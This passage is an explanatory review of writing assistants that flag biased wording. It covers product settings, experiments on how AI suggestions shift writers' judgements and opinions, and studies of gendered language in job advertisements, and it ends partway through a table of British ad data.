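Software that shows suggestions can also filter some out before the writer sees them. When Microsoft introduced sentence rewrites in 2020, its researchers compiled a block list of words more likely to cause offence, and Word did not show rewrites containing them. Grammarly's *Our commitment to the responsible innovation and development of AI* says the company also filters AI suggestions to reduce harmful content. Few people would want a rewrite containing a slur, but a developer could use the same method to block every rewrite containing "lovely".

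### Defaults and switches

Microsoft left Word's inclusiveness check off by default because it wanted users to have control. The Florida Bar's *How to Enable the ‘Inclusiveness’ Editor in Microsoft Word* says many users are unaware of the check, mainly because it is off by default. The Register reported that Google turned its version on by default for business users of Docs, but leaving a setting on is weak evidence that a user consents to it.

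Writers may also have to pay to see these suggestions. In August 2025, Grammarly listed inclusive-language suggestions as available on its Pro and Enterprise plans but not on its free plan.

Microsoft does not appear to have removed the inclusiveness check, though it has recently removed several other writing features. On October 31, 2025, it retired the browser extensions for Editor, its writing checker, and built their writing help into its Edge browser. In September 2026, it announced that it would remove the Similarity Checker, which looks for unoriginal text, from Word, but that other writing and editing features would be unaffected (Microsoft, 2026).

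Some switches control more than others. Word's inclusiveness settings turn a whole category on or off for every document a person writes in that copy of the program. A manager who turns off the check for gender-specific language while writing a story about a showgirl also turns it off for Dana's review.

ProWritingAid's *Check your writing for inclusive language*, a help page for another writing assistant, describes narrower switches. "Disable Rule" permanently turns off one suggestion in all the user's documents but leaves the others on. A user who wants none of the inclusive-language suggestions has to disable each one as it appears.

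Grammarly's settings are more flexible in some ways. According to *Customize the Grammarly agent*, a help page from Superhuman, the company that now makes Grammarly, users can hide some, but not all, types of suggestion, limit the assistant to certain places such as email, and write instructions in their own words. A manager could presumably tell it to point out reviews that describe someone's personality but not their work. Grammarly's examples of suggestions that paying users can hide include passive voice, Oxford commas and personal pronouns, but not inclusive language.

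### How many alternatives, and how much explanation

Some people told Microsoft that their writing style mattered to their work and that they didn't want an algorithm rewriting their prose. Partly for this reason, Word's 2020 rewrite tool offered three alternatives, which writers could use as starting points.

Showing several alternatives can also raise the question of what Dana did. If the assistant offers "helped restore the system", "restored the system" and "led the work to restore the system", the manager can see that these make different claims about Dana. With only one alternative, the manager seems to be choosing between a biased sentence and a corrected one. Developers should still include the original in the list, because offering only rewrites assumes that the sentence needs changing.

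Microsoft included explanations in Word partly because teachers wanted students to learn and not just have their work fixed. Grammarly says its explanations help users decide whether to accept a suggestion. An explanation has to be specific to serve either purpose. "This word may show gender bias" gives Dana's manager little guidance, whereas "this doesn't say what Dana did to fix the system" identifies what is missing.

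People also differ in the kind of warning they want. In *Wanted*, Di Bonaventura, Nwachukwu and Stoica (2025) asked 19 people at a workshop, 18 of them women, how they would like to learn about gender bias in a language model, and let them give more than one answer. Eight wanted a visual display, such as biased examples or highlighted words, and seven wanted scores on standard tests. Three wanted explanations, two caution alerts, and two information about the data behind the model. One wanted the model to give a logical argument for its output.

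The order of these preferences is not reliable. The group was small, and the question listed test scores and displays of biased examples as possible answers, which may have made those more popular. The study also concerned warnings that a model is biased, which are very different from a warning that your own sentence about Dana is biased. Even a warning that people like and notice may not stop a model's suggestions from changing their views.

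### Asking the writer for a reason

An assistant can also require the writer to explain a decision. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether this makes students less likely to accept bad AI advice. The advice concerned academic writing in general, not biased wording.

Students on a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then produced eight suggestions for each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions were:

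- a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references;
- an irrelevant source of data;
- an illogical interpretation of possible results;
- a structure that put the main hypothesis after a long background section.

A note on the screen told all the students that AI content can include mistakes.

The researchers randomly assigned students to different ways of responding to suggestions. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Another group of 64 did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

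| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Having to give a reason reduced acceptance of all four flawed suggestions. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that students became more suspicious of suggestions in general. The share of students who accepted all eight suggestions fell from 31% to 16%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

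Another 62 students first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, which is closer to how commercial chatbots present revisions. In this group, 32% accepted everything, almost the same share as in the group that decided on each suggestion separately. Requiring more clicks without asking for reasons therefore seems to have made little difference. A software error prevented students who chose "some" from selecting several suggestions, so the researchers could not compare this group's other decisions.

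Many of the reasons students gave were superficial. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some pasted the same reason several times. Of those who rejected the fabricated theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem, while 24 said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Those 24 were right to reject it, but the same reasoning could lead them to reject a sound counterargument.

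Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may have worked by slowing students down or making them suspect that something was wrong. They did not measure whether the revised proposals were better. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The comparison between the two groups is still good evidence that asking for reasons can make people more selective.

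Requiring a reason is less certain to help with bias corrections. The researchers knew which suggestions were flawed because they had designed them that way, but there is no established right answer about whether "lovely" reflects a stereotype. A manager could reject a good flag and sincerely explain that Dana is lovely. Requiring a reason is more promising when a suggestion changes a factual claim, because to justify "restored the system", the manager would have to remember who restored it.

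The extra time would matter in an office. A manager handling eight suggestions in each of ten reviews would spend about 50 minutes deciding and giving reasons, compared with 20 minutes for deciding alone, based on the median times for students who did not accept everything. An assistant could save some of that time by asking for a reason only when a suggestion changes the account of what someone did, and letting the manager make simple word changes, such as replacing "policeman", with a click.

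## What writing with corrected suggestions does to the writer's judgement

A manager who accepts "restored the system" in Dana's review may come to think better of Dana, because people tend to believe what they have written. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect, after an experiment by Higgins and Rholes (1978). Participants read about a man and then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted the description to suit that person, and afterwards their own memories and opinions of the man were slanted the same way.

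Liu and colleagues designed their hiring experiment around the idea that the words people write can change their own judgement. Bias training requires people to notice their stereotypes and hold them back, which takes effort and can make the stereotypes return more strongly. Using different words supplied by an assistant takes much less effort. A writer who describes a woman as analytical is then supposed to start seeing her that way.

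In the 1978 experiment, though, people chose the slanted words themselves. Someone who presses a key to insert a suggested phrase composes far less, so showing that the effect still occurs requires separate evidence.

### The hiring experiment

Liu and colleagues recruited 672 American adults online, without selecting for hiring experience. Participants read the résumés of Jennifer and John, two recent graduates applying for a financial analyst job, then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, they saw three short phrases suggested by GPT-4o. They had to look at suggestions at least eight times but could ignore all of them.

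The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of suggestion for Jennifer: competence (such as "confident in financial analysis"), warmth (such as "makes others feel included") or neutral (such as "learns from feedback"). The suggestions for John were always neutral. The assistant matched the tone of the sentence, so it also suggested criticisms. Someone who began to criticise Jennifer might see "takes charge too much" in the competence group, "hesitant to take the lead" in the warmth group, or "a bit of a perfectionist" in the neutral group.

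Participants then reread both evaluations and rated the candidates on eight traits. They chose one candidate to hire and recommended a starting salary for each, between $55,000 and $80,000. They also said which candidate they would trust to lead a difficult project and which they would enjoy working with more.

On average, the participants accepted 73% of the assistant's suggestions for Jennifer, and 39% of the words in their evaluations of her came from the assistant. In comments at the end, most showed no sign of realising that the suggestions were meant to change how they described her, and some praised the tool as easy and helpful.

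The suggestions clearly changed the text. Compared with neutral suggestions, the competence suggestions added competence words and removed about three warmth words from a 150-word evaluation. The warmth suggestions added four or five warmth words and removed about one competence word. GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern, but two of the average warmth ratings, 0.41 and 0.70, are below the scale's stated minimum of 1. Either the scoring or the reporting was wrong, so the word counts are better evidence.

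### What happened to the judgements

Each group had a little over 220 people.

| | Competence suggestions | Neutral suggestions | Warmth suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy working with Jennifer more | 126 people | 149 people | 158 people |
| Would hire Jennifer | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Average salary for Jennifer | $64,446 | $64,132 | $64,174 |
| Average salary for John | $64,802 | $65,116 | $64,845 |
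| John's advantage | $356 | $984 | $671 |

The hiring percentages are close enough for chance to explain the differences (p = 0.49), and most participants in every group chose John.

On leadership, 98 people in the competence group trusted Jennifer over John with a difficult project, compared with 75 in the warmth group. That difference was significant, but the competence group did not differ reliably from the neutral group, and a test across all three groups narrowly missed significance. The results are some evidence that an assistant full of stereotyped phrases does harm, but much weaker evidence that counter-stereotypical phrases improve on neutral ones.

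The trait ratings have the same weakness. Compared with neutral suggestions, competence suggestions had no statistically significant effect on Jennifer's ratings for technical skill, experience, leadership or assertiveness. Technical skill came closest to significance, rising by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. Her ratings for warmth and friendliness clearly fell, by 0.39 and 0.30 points. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that participants evaluated Jennifer as more competent, but that claim is supported mainly by the comparison with the warmth group.

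### Whether the salary gap closed

Participants given competence suggestions still offered John a salary $356 higher than Jennifer's, though the gap was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues overstate this result in their online summary, where they say the gap "disappeared entirely".

Liu and colleagues tested whether each group's gap differed from zero. It did in the neutral group (p = 0.002) and the warmth group (p = 0.025), but not in the competence group (p = 0.28). These tests can't establish that the suggestions narrowed the gap, because a gap of $356 may be statistically indistinguishable from both zero and $984. Establishing that would require a direct comparison of the two gaps, which the paper does not include.

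The published figures allow a rough version of it. A t value is the average gap divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary from sample to sample. Dividing each gap by its t value therefore recovers the standard error:

Neutral group: 984 / 3.18 ≈ 309

Competence group: 356 / 1.09 ≈ 327

Difference between the gaps: 984 − 356 = 628

Standard error of that difference: √(309² + 327²) ≈ 450

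t = 628 / 450 ≈ 1.4

A t value of 1.4 gives a p value of about 0.16. If the suggestions had no effect on the gap, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gap about $250 wider to one about $1,500 narrower, so the results are compatible with both a useful effect on pay and no effect.

Other salary results are reasons for caution. Jennifer's average offer was $314 higher in the competence group than in the neutral group, and John's was $314 lower, although his suggestions were neutral in both. Half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from lower offers to John. Perhaps he looked less impressive beside a more confident Jennifer, or perhaps this was chance. If wording drives pay, the warmth suggestions should have widened the gap, but it was smaller in the warmth group than in the neutral group.

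It is also unclear how much of the original gap was due to gender. The candidates' qualifications nearly matched, but John's résumé suited the job slightly better. He had "worked on financial data analysis" as a research assistant, while Jennifer had "supported data entry". He was also treasurer of the student finance club. Liu and colleagues did not run a version with the names swapped, so they can't separate the effect of a woman's name from that of these details. Stereotypes evidently played some part, since one participant in the neutral group rejected Jennifer as "too kind for this type of industry". But if John's experience earned him part of his lead, a fair result would still leave a gap in his favour.

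The differences between the résumés do not spoil the comparison between groups, because everyone read the same two.

### Why participants liked Jennifer less

Liu and colleagues call the drop in liking "backlash-like" because it may be a social penalty for departing from what is expected of one's group. This is a reasonable suspicion, since earlier research has found that people often dislike women who seem assertive or self-promoting, but Liu and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause.

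The wording of the suggestions may be a simpler explanation. When a participant in the competence group began a criticism, the assistant could offer "less approachable in group settings", "less attuned to others' needs" or "sometimes slow to build rapport". Most people would rather not work with a man or a woman like that. The criticisms in the neutral group, such as "occasionally slow to adapt", concerned experience and working habits. Participants then rated several traits, including whether the candidate was "warm, approachable, and easy to work with". Someone who had just written that Jennifer was less approachable could mark her down on that item without resenting her ambition.

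To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could suggest the same phrases to people writing about John. If those writers' liking for him fell as much as it did for Jennifer, the phrases would explain the drop. If it fell less, backlash would be a better explanation. Researchers could also remove the social criticisms and see whether praise for Jennifer's analytical skill still made people like her less.

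Even in the competence group, about 57% of participants said they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John, so she lost part of her advantage but did not become unpopular. The result is still a warning to developers, because their assistant added competence words partly by replacing warmth words. An evaluation can call someone both analytical and supportive.

### Whether writing was the cause

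If the competence suggestions did improve opinions of Jennifer, the cause could have been the act of writing, as the saying-is-believing effect predicts, or something else in the experiment.

One possibility is that participants learned something new about Jennifer from the suggestions. GPT-4o generated them using a copy of her résumé that included a letter from her internship supervisor. In the letter participants read, she "took a little longer than some interns to adapt". For the competence group, the researchers gave the model an altered letter in which she "adapted quickly to the fast pace of our projects". A suggestion could therefore praise Jennifer for something that the participants' version of the résumé contradicted. The résumé was no longer on the screen, so a participant could easily mistake this praise for a detail they had forgotten.

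A participant who believes that a candidate adapted quickly has good reason to trust her with a hard project. Trusting her would be a sensible response to false information, and the participant's stereotypes might be as strong as before.

Another possibility is that participants consulted their own written evaluations, which stayed at the top of the screen while they rated the candidates' traits. A person who reads "decisive under pressure" and then gives a high mark for confidence may be summarising the text in front of them. One participant said they chose Jennifer because the earlier ratings had favoured her. Suggested phrases can evidently affect the ratings and, through them, the decision, but each step could happen without any change in what the person believes about women.

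If writing the assistant's words changes the writer's mind, people who used more of them should have changed their minds more. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring how many suggestions each person saw, what share they accepted, how much they edited, how much of the final text came from the assistant, and how long they spent reading suggestions. None of these measures consistently predicted the salary people offered Jennifer or her chances of being hired. In the competence group, people whose evaluations contained more of the assistant's text did not offer her more money.

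Liu and colleagues suggest that merely seeing the phrases may be enough. That is possible, but this analysis is weak evidence either way because participants decided for themselves how much to accept. Someone who accepts everything may be persuaded or may just want to finish.

Every participant wrote with suggestions, so the experiment can't show how these evaluations differ from what people would have written alone. Jennifer was also the only woman they judged, so it can't show whether a better opinion of her would extend to other female applicants, as it would if the stereotype itself had weakened.

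### Opinions on public issues

Research on political opinions provides better evidence that autocomplete can change a writer's mind. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote a short essay on a disputed issue while an assistant offered suggestions that favoured one side.

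The first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) had 1,485 participants and concerned standardised tests in education. GPT-3.5 offered one group passages of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and participants could insert them with the Tab key. A control group wrote without help. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

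People who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a five-point scale. That is about an eighth of the distance between the ends of the scale, which is a lot for one short essay. The assistant also had more influence than the list of arguments, so getting the arguments while writing made a difference. People were therefore unlikely to be responding only to new information.

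In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier to measure how far each person's views shifted. The assistant, which now used GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The views of participants who used it again shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not.

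Most participants who saw the biased suggestions described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

Warnings do work in some other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that made systematic errors. A message stressing the risk of error made them less likely to take on its bias. The warning probably worked here because participants knew that the correct answer depended on the proportion of dark and light cells, and could check the AI against the picture. Someone warned about a slanted argument on the death penalty has no similar way to check it, and neither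 does a manager wondering whether "warm" is the right word for Jennifer.

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible explanations for the shift in attitudes:

- People may adjust their opinion to avoid the discomfort of having written something they don't believe.
- They may infer their opinion from what they have written, much as they would infer someone else's.
- The arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey.

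The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, but one result counts against any that depend on participants inserting the assistant's text. About 30% of the assisted participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and attitudes shifted among them too. Scientific American reports the same across the various topics for people who used none of the suggested text.

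These experiments support one part of the case for bias-correcting assistants: suggestions can change what a writer thinks. They don't show that such an assistant reduces stereotypes. Arguing about school tests is different from describing a job applicant in three words, and people may hold their views of women more firmly than their views on fracking. An assistant trained in a way that makes it describe women as supportive and men as analytical could also strengthen those associations without the writer noticing.

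### What writers do when a suggestion appears

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible account of how suggestions can influence even people who reject all of them. They asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that was either positive or critical about it. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

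Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds, and writers often pause to work out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, complained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Many stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and began asking whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is an easier test to pass. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of suggested criticisms because "they weren't wrong".

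Writers then shortened the suggestions, replaced words, and added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the main idea. One person accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt obliged to explain why they had said it and wrote about a personal experience. Others argued against the suggestions, which still determined their subject. Nearly all of them felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

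Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. When participants saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that their essay mentioned it were 3.97 times as high. Counting only the words participants typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If 20% of writers would mention loneliness without a suggestion (odds of 1 to 4), the first ratio would raise that share to about 50% and the second to about 29%.

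Some of this association probably arose because people's writing influenced the suggestions they got. The assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so a person who had already started writing about loneliness was more likely to get a suggestion about it. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because the researchers in the earlier experiment assigned people to a positive or a critical assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and isolation, while people with the positive one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family.

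The interviews suggest both a benefit and a risk for bias correction. When an assistant offers "diagnosed the fault", Dana's manager may remember that she did that, a relevant fact the manager had overlooked, and add how she found it. But a manager who barely remembers the outage may accept the phrase because it isn't obviously wrong, and then invent a reason to believe it. In both cases the manager would probably feel in control and think better of Dana, but the better opinion would rest on evidence only in the first case.

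The sessions were a deliberately strong test, because the assistant openly took a position and interrupted often. An assistant that people call up by pressing a key, as in the hiring experiment, would probably interrupt their thinking less. The interviews also covered only 19 people.

### Advice that reinforces or reverses a stereotype

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) measured people's stereotypes before and after an AI gave them advice, which Liu and colleagues did not do. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose traits that matched their first impression. Other people had already rated how strongly they associated each trait with men or women. The gender stereotyping score was the difference between the average ratings of the traits chosen for men and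 for women.

Participants first judged 24 faces alone, and every group chose more stereotypically male traits for men than for women. They then judged 24 new faces with recommendations that the researchers had prepared but that participants believed came from an AI analysing the photographs. The recommendations followed gender stereotypes, reversed them or, in some groups, were neutral or mixed. Stereotypical advice increased the bias, while counter-stereotypical advice reversed it, so that participants chose more stereotypically male traits for women than for men.

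Counter-stereotypical advice reversed people's bias, but by less than stereotypical advice increased it. Allan and colleagues divided the bias in people's choices by the bias in the advice. In the second experiment, this ratio was 46% for stereotypical advice and 29% for counter-stereotypical advice. They conclude that advice carries over less well when it challenges stereotypes. But part of the difference arises because people already had some stereotypical bias. Stereotypical advice added to it, while counter-stereotypical advice had to cancel it before it could produce a bias in the other direction. Even if both kinds of advice had shifted people's choices equally far, the ratio would have been lower for counter-stereotypical advice.

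People agreed with advice about women equally often whether or not it was stereotypical. When the advice was about men, they were more reluctant to accept traits they associated with women. Writers might therefore resist an assistant's suggestions to describe men as warmer more than its suggestions to describe women as more competent.

In the first two experiments, the AI's advice consisted of highlighted traits. In the other two, participants read descriptions of about 30 words that GPT-3.5 had written around the chosen traits. These explanations made counter-stereotypical advice more persuasive, but not stereotypical advice. People may need a reason to accept an unexpected description but not a familiar one. If so, autocomplete is a poor way to present counter-stereotypical suggestions, because it offers a phrase without an explanation.

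These experiments show that people follow advice, but give weaker evidence about what people believe. The recommendations stayed on the screen while participants chose, and they had no other information about the strangers, so agreeing was easy. Participants did not write anything, and Allan and colleagues did not test them again without the advice. Reversing a bias also does not remove it. Someone who assumes that an unfamiliar woman is more assertive than an unfamiliar man is still judging both by their gender.

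Neutral descriptions came closer to removing the bias. In the third experiment, they left no detectable difference between the traits chosen for men and for women. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 could paraphrase the traits, and people followed its neutral descriptions less often, so some bias remained. These results support the alternative standard of describing similar people alike, although small changes in wording can evidently weaken its effect.

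### An earlier study that found no transfer

*Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of a writing assistant on gender bias. The study used reviews of business plans that 231 people wrote in German. Fifty-two were students in a university class who got advice on features such as sentence length from a program without a language model. The other 179 took part online. Forty of them wrote without help, and the rest received suggestions for their next sentence from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

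One of the measures counted how often each word appeared near words for men and near words for women:

bias(w) = log(P(w | m) / P(w | f))

Here P(w | m) is the probability of finding the word w near a male term such as "he", and P(w | f) is the same for a female term. A word scores 0 if it is equally likely to appear near either. If "ambitious" is twice as likely to appear near male terms as near female ones, it scores log 2, or about 0.69. On this and two other measures, the researchers found no significant difference between reviews written with a language model's suggestions and those written without them.

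Wambsganss and colleagues are optimistic about using such tools in classrooms. But they also found no bias in the suggestions, though they did find some in GPT-2's internal representations of words. Because the writers had no measurable bias to pick up, the result doesn't show whether they would have resisted it. People may also have little occasion to describe men and women differently when reviewing a business plan, and groups of 40 to 50 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

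The study does establish that a biased model does not necessarily produce biased suggestions in every task. Finding out whether an assistant is harming its users' judgement requires examining what it suggests to them.

### How long the effects last

Nobody has shown that an assistant's corrections change a writer's judgement for longer than a single session. Liu and colleagues asked participants for salary and hiring choices straight after the writing task. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the essay but not weeks after it. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift lasts weeks or months, or whether repeated use would add to it.

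The tissue experiments come closest to testing what happens when people stop using the assistant. Participants classified 60 samples with the AI's help and then 25 without it, which let the researchers check whether participants kept making the AI's errors. This is the right kind of test, but it tracked participants for only minutes, and the bias concerned coloured cells rather than people.

A manager who writes dozens of reviews a year with counter-stereotypical suggestions might begin to look for analytical skill in everyone and need the suggestions less. The manager might instead accept the phrases out of habit, without thinking about Dana, and go back to "lovely" on the first day without the assistant. Within a single short essay, some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed had stopped reading suggestions in full before accepting them.

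A convincing study would randomly assign managers to use different assistants, or none, for several months. The researchers would then switch the assistants off and ask the managers to evaluate new people whose records were identical apart from the names. If the managers who had used a bias-correcting assistant treated the men and women more alike than the others did, their judgement would have changed along with their wording.

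## What corrected wording does to readers

Correcting a text can also change how readers respond to it, but the effect of the wording is often hard to isolate. For instance, the committee that reads a reference letter also sees the candidate's record. *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011) cites a study of letters for university jobs in psychology. Candidates whose letters used more communal terms were less likely to get the job. The wording may have hurt them, or referees may have praised the kindness of candidates who had weaker records.

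Job advertisements are a better test because researchers can change an ad's wording while keeping the job, pay and employer the same, then count who clicks, inquires or applies.

In most of these studies, people edited the ads by hand or by following written rules. The results therefore test the assumption that better wording changes what readers do, but not the writing assistants that rely on it. Those assistants may not agree on which ads need correcting. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) compared four commercial checkers on about 160,000 German ads and found that they assessed the ads differently, although all four drew on the same psychological research.

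### Masculine words and belonging

Removing masculine words from job ads became popular largely because of research by Gaucher and colleagues. They compiled lists of words that psychologists had linked to stereotypes of men, such as "competitive", or of women, such as "supportive". In 493 Canadian ads, masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs like plumbing and 0.70% for female-dominated jobs like nursing. In a 300-word ad, that is about three masculine words versus two. The use of feminine words did not differ reliably between the two groups.

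The researchers then wrote a masculine and a feminine version of several ads. The masculine ad for a nurse described the employer as "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", and the feminine one as "committed to providing top quality health care". Ninety-six psychology students rated the ads' appeal out of 7. The women gave the masculine versions an average of 4.16 and the feminine versions 4.50. The men rated the masculine versions higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

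In another experiment, 118 women each read one version of a job ad for an estate agent. The masculine version again appealed less (3.86 against 4.34). The women who read it expected to fit in less well but were just as confident that they could do the job. No student in any of the experiments named the wording as an influence.

Masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine test ads, more than eight times the share in real ads for male-dominated jobs. The experiments also had no neutral version, so it is unclear whether the masculine words put women off or the feminine ones attracted them. Rating a job takes a few seconds and applying for one can take an evening, so the ratings may not predict who would apply.

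### Tests with real job seekers

Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, found almost no effect in a much larger set of real ads. They used data from a North American recruiting platform on 296,000 postings and about 487,000 job seekers, and scored how feminine or masculine each posting's language was. When the language was one standard deviation more feminine, the probability that a woman would inquire about the job, compared with a man, was 0.3% higher. Even if that means 0.3 percentage points, it is only about three extra inquiries per thousand women who saw the ad.

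MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women* describes an experiment in which researchers surveyed 2,500 job seekers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and offered them a link to a part-time job as a research assistant. The roughly 1,500 who clicked it saw a feminine description with words like "supportive", a masculine one with words like "assertive", or a neutral one. The wording had no statistically significant effect on how likely women were to apply.

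Castilla and Rho conclude that changing the language of job ads has little effect on diversity in practice. The platform data support this conclusion better than the experiment does. With about 500 men and women combined per version, the experiment could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points. Women were also more interested than men in the job used in the experiment, so they may have had little doubt that they belonged in it.

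He and Kang (2025), in *Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity*, reached the opposite conclusion. They first looked at several hundred ads from a large Canadian employer. Women made up 41% of applicants for ads with below-average masculine wording and 34% for ads with above-average masculine wording, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*. But the ads were for different jobs, and a job that attracts few women for other reasons may also have an ad with many masculine words.

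For a better test, He and Kang persuaded a Canadian investment firm to let them edit an entry-level job ad that it reposted about once a month. *A fair hiring hack* reports that the edits reduced masculine words from 1.52% of the text to 0.6%. The share of women among applicants immediately rose by about 4%, which probably means percentage points, and the increase lasted for the ten months the researchers tracked. Women made up about a fifth of the 3,503 applicants over the whole period, so four points would be a sizeable change.

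A slow trend towards more women in finance would not easily explain an immediate jump. However, He and Kang studied only one ad at one firm and had no similar job with an unedited ad for comparison. Applications from men rose as well, so the firm may have done something else that year to attract applicants, such as recruiting at more universities. The new wording may also have appealed to some men. In a follow-up experiment, men for whom being a man was less central to their identity preferred the edited ad.

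It is less clear which women the edited ad attracted. In the earlier working paper that UCLA Anderson Review describes, women were more likely to apply to the edited ad regardless of how strongly they identified with their gender. In the later account by Kang and He, the effect appeared only among women who identified strongly with their gender.

### Spanish and German job titles

"Competitive" has masculine associations, but the Spanish word "ingeniero" (engineer) is grammatically masculine, like the German "Lehrer" (teacher). For *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) worked with a Latin American technology job site to test neutral alternatives. For about seven months in 2020, the site's staff rewrote a random half of the ads it received, such as by changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera/o". Applicants did not know about the experiment.

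Across 2,201 ads and 104,680 applications, the average effect on women's share of applicants was almost exactly zero. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a rise of 1.3 percentage points or more.

The result was different for ads whose neutral wording stood out. Del Carpio and Fujiwara compared each ad with its "neighbours", ads for similar jobs posted within three days of it, which a job seeker would probably see in the same list. Because the site picked ads at random, the share of neighbours assigned neutral wording also varied at random. In the quarter of ads where this share was lowest, about 20% on average, neutral wording raised women's share of applicants by 3.9 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of applicants to unedited ads. Where more of the neighbours had neutral wording, the estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

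Economists call this a spillover, because changing one ad alters the effect of changing another. In the 2023 version of their paper, Del Carpio and Fujiwara reported a different headline result, an effect for non-remote jobs in certain fields. In their 2025 revision, they find no clear difference between remote and non-remote jobs. That is a reason for caution, since researchers who examine enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them. The spillover result has better support, because it disappears when the researchers replace an ad's neighbours with ads posted one or two months later.

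Del Carpio and Fujiwara showed 546 women who had trained for technology jobs two fictional job ads, one in the generic masculine and one in neutral wording. The women rated the firm with the neutral ad 25% higher for inclusive culture and 10% higher for work-life balance, and expected it to employ more women, but they were no more likely to think they met the job's requirements. Most of these effects were larger for the second ad a woman saw, when she could compare it with the first.

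*The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 1,898 job ads in three fields in Germany. The experiment changed only the job title, by adding three characters, so that "Entwickler" (developer) became "Entwickler:in". In business and management, the new titles raised the average number of applications from women by about 2.4 per ad, from 4.9 under the old titles, an increase of nearly 50%. There was no significant effect in marketing and sales, in IT overall, or in the three fields pooled. Women's share of applicants did not change in the pooled data either.

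The 50% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no increase to nearly double. It may also be too high because it comes from a Tobit model, a type of regression that treats ads with no female applicants (about 30% of the ads) as if their true value could be below zero. The model's coefficient is usually larger than the change in actual applications.

Gorny and colleagues explain the pattern by what women already believe about each field. Women may be too pessimistic about IT for a title to change their minds, and may already expect to be welcome in marketing, which would leave business and management as the only field where a title could persuade them. This is plausible, but women hold 44% of jobs in business and management and 54% in marketing and sales, a small difference to explain why the effect appears in one field and not the other. The explanation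 could also fit almost any pattern across three fields. The new titles also seemed to attract more women to IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry, which is somewhat better evidence for the explanation, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

In their experiment, Gorny and colleagues found no fall in men's applications under the new titles in any of the three fields. The 178 people with hiring experience whom they asked had widely expected the titles to put men off.

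### 28.6 million British advertisements

In *Language in job advertisements*, Hu, Denier and colleagues scored 28.6 million British ads from 2018 to 2023 on six kinds of wording. They estimated how each kind affected women's share of the workforce across 189 combinations of industry and occupation. The table shows the estimated change in that share, in percentage points, when wording moves one point towards the feminine or inclusive end of a 100-point scale.

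| Kind of wording | Examples | Change in women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns and pronouns | "she" against "he" | −0.07 |
| Personality | "caring" against "confident" | −0.26 |
| Work roles | social skills against working under pressure | −0.10 |
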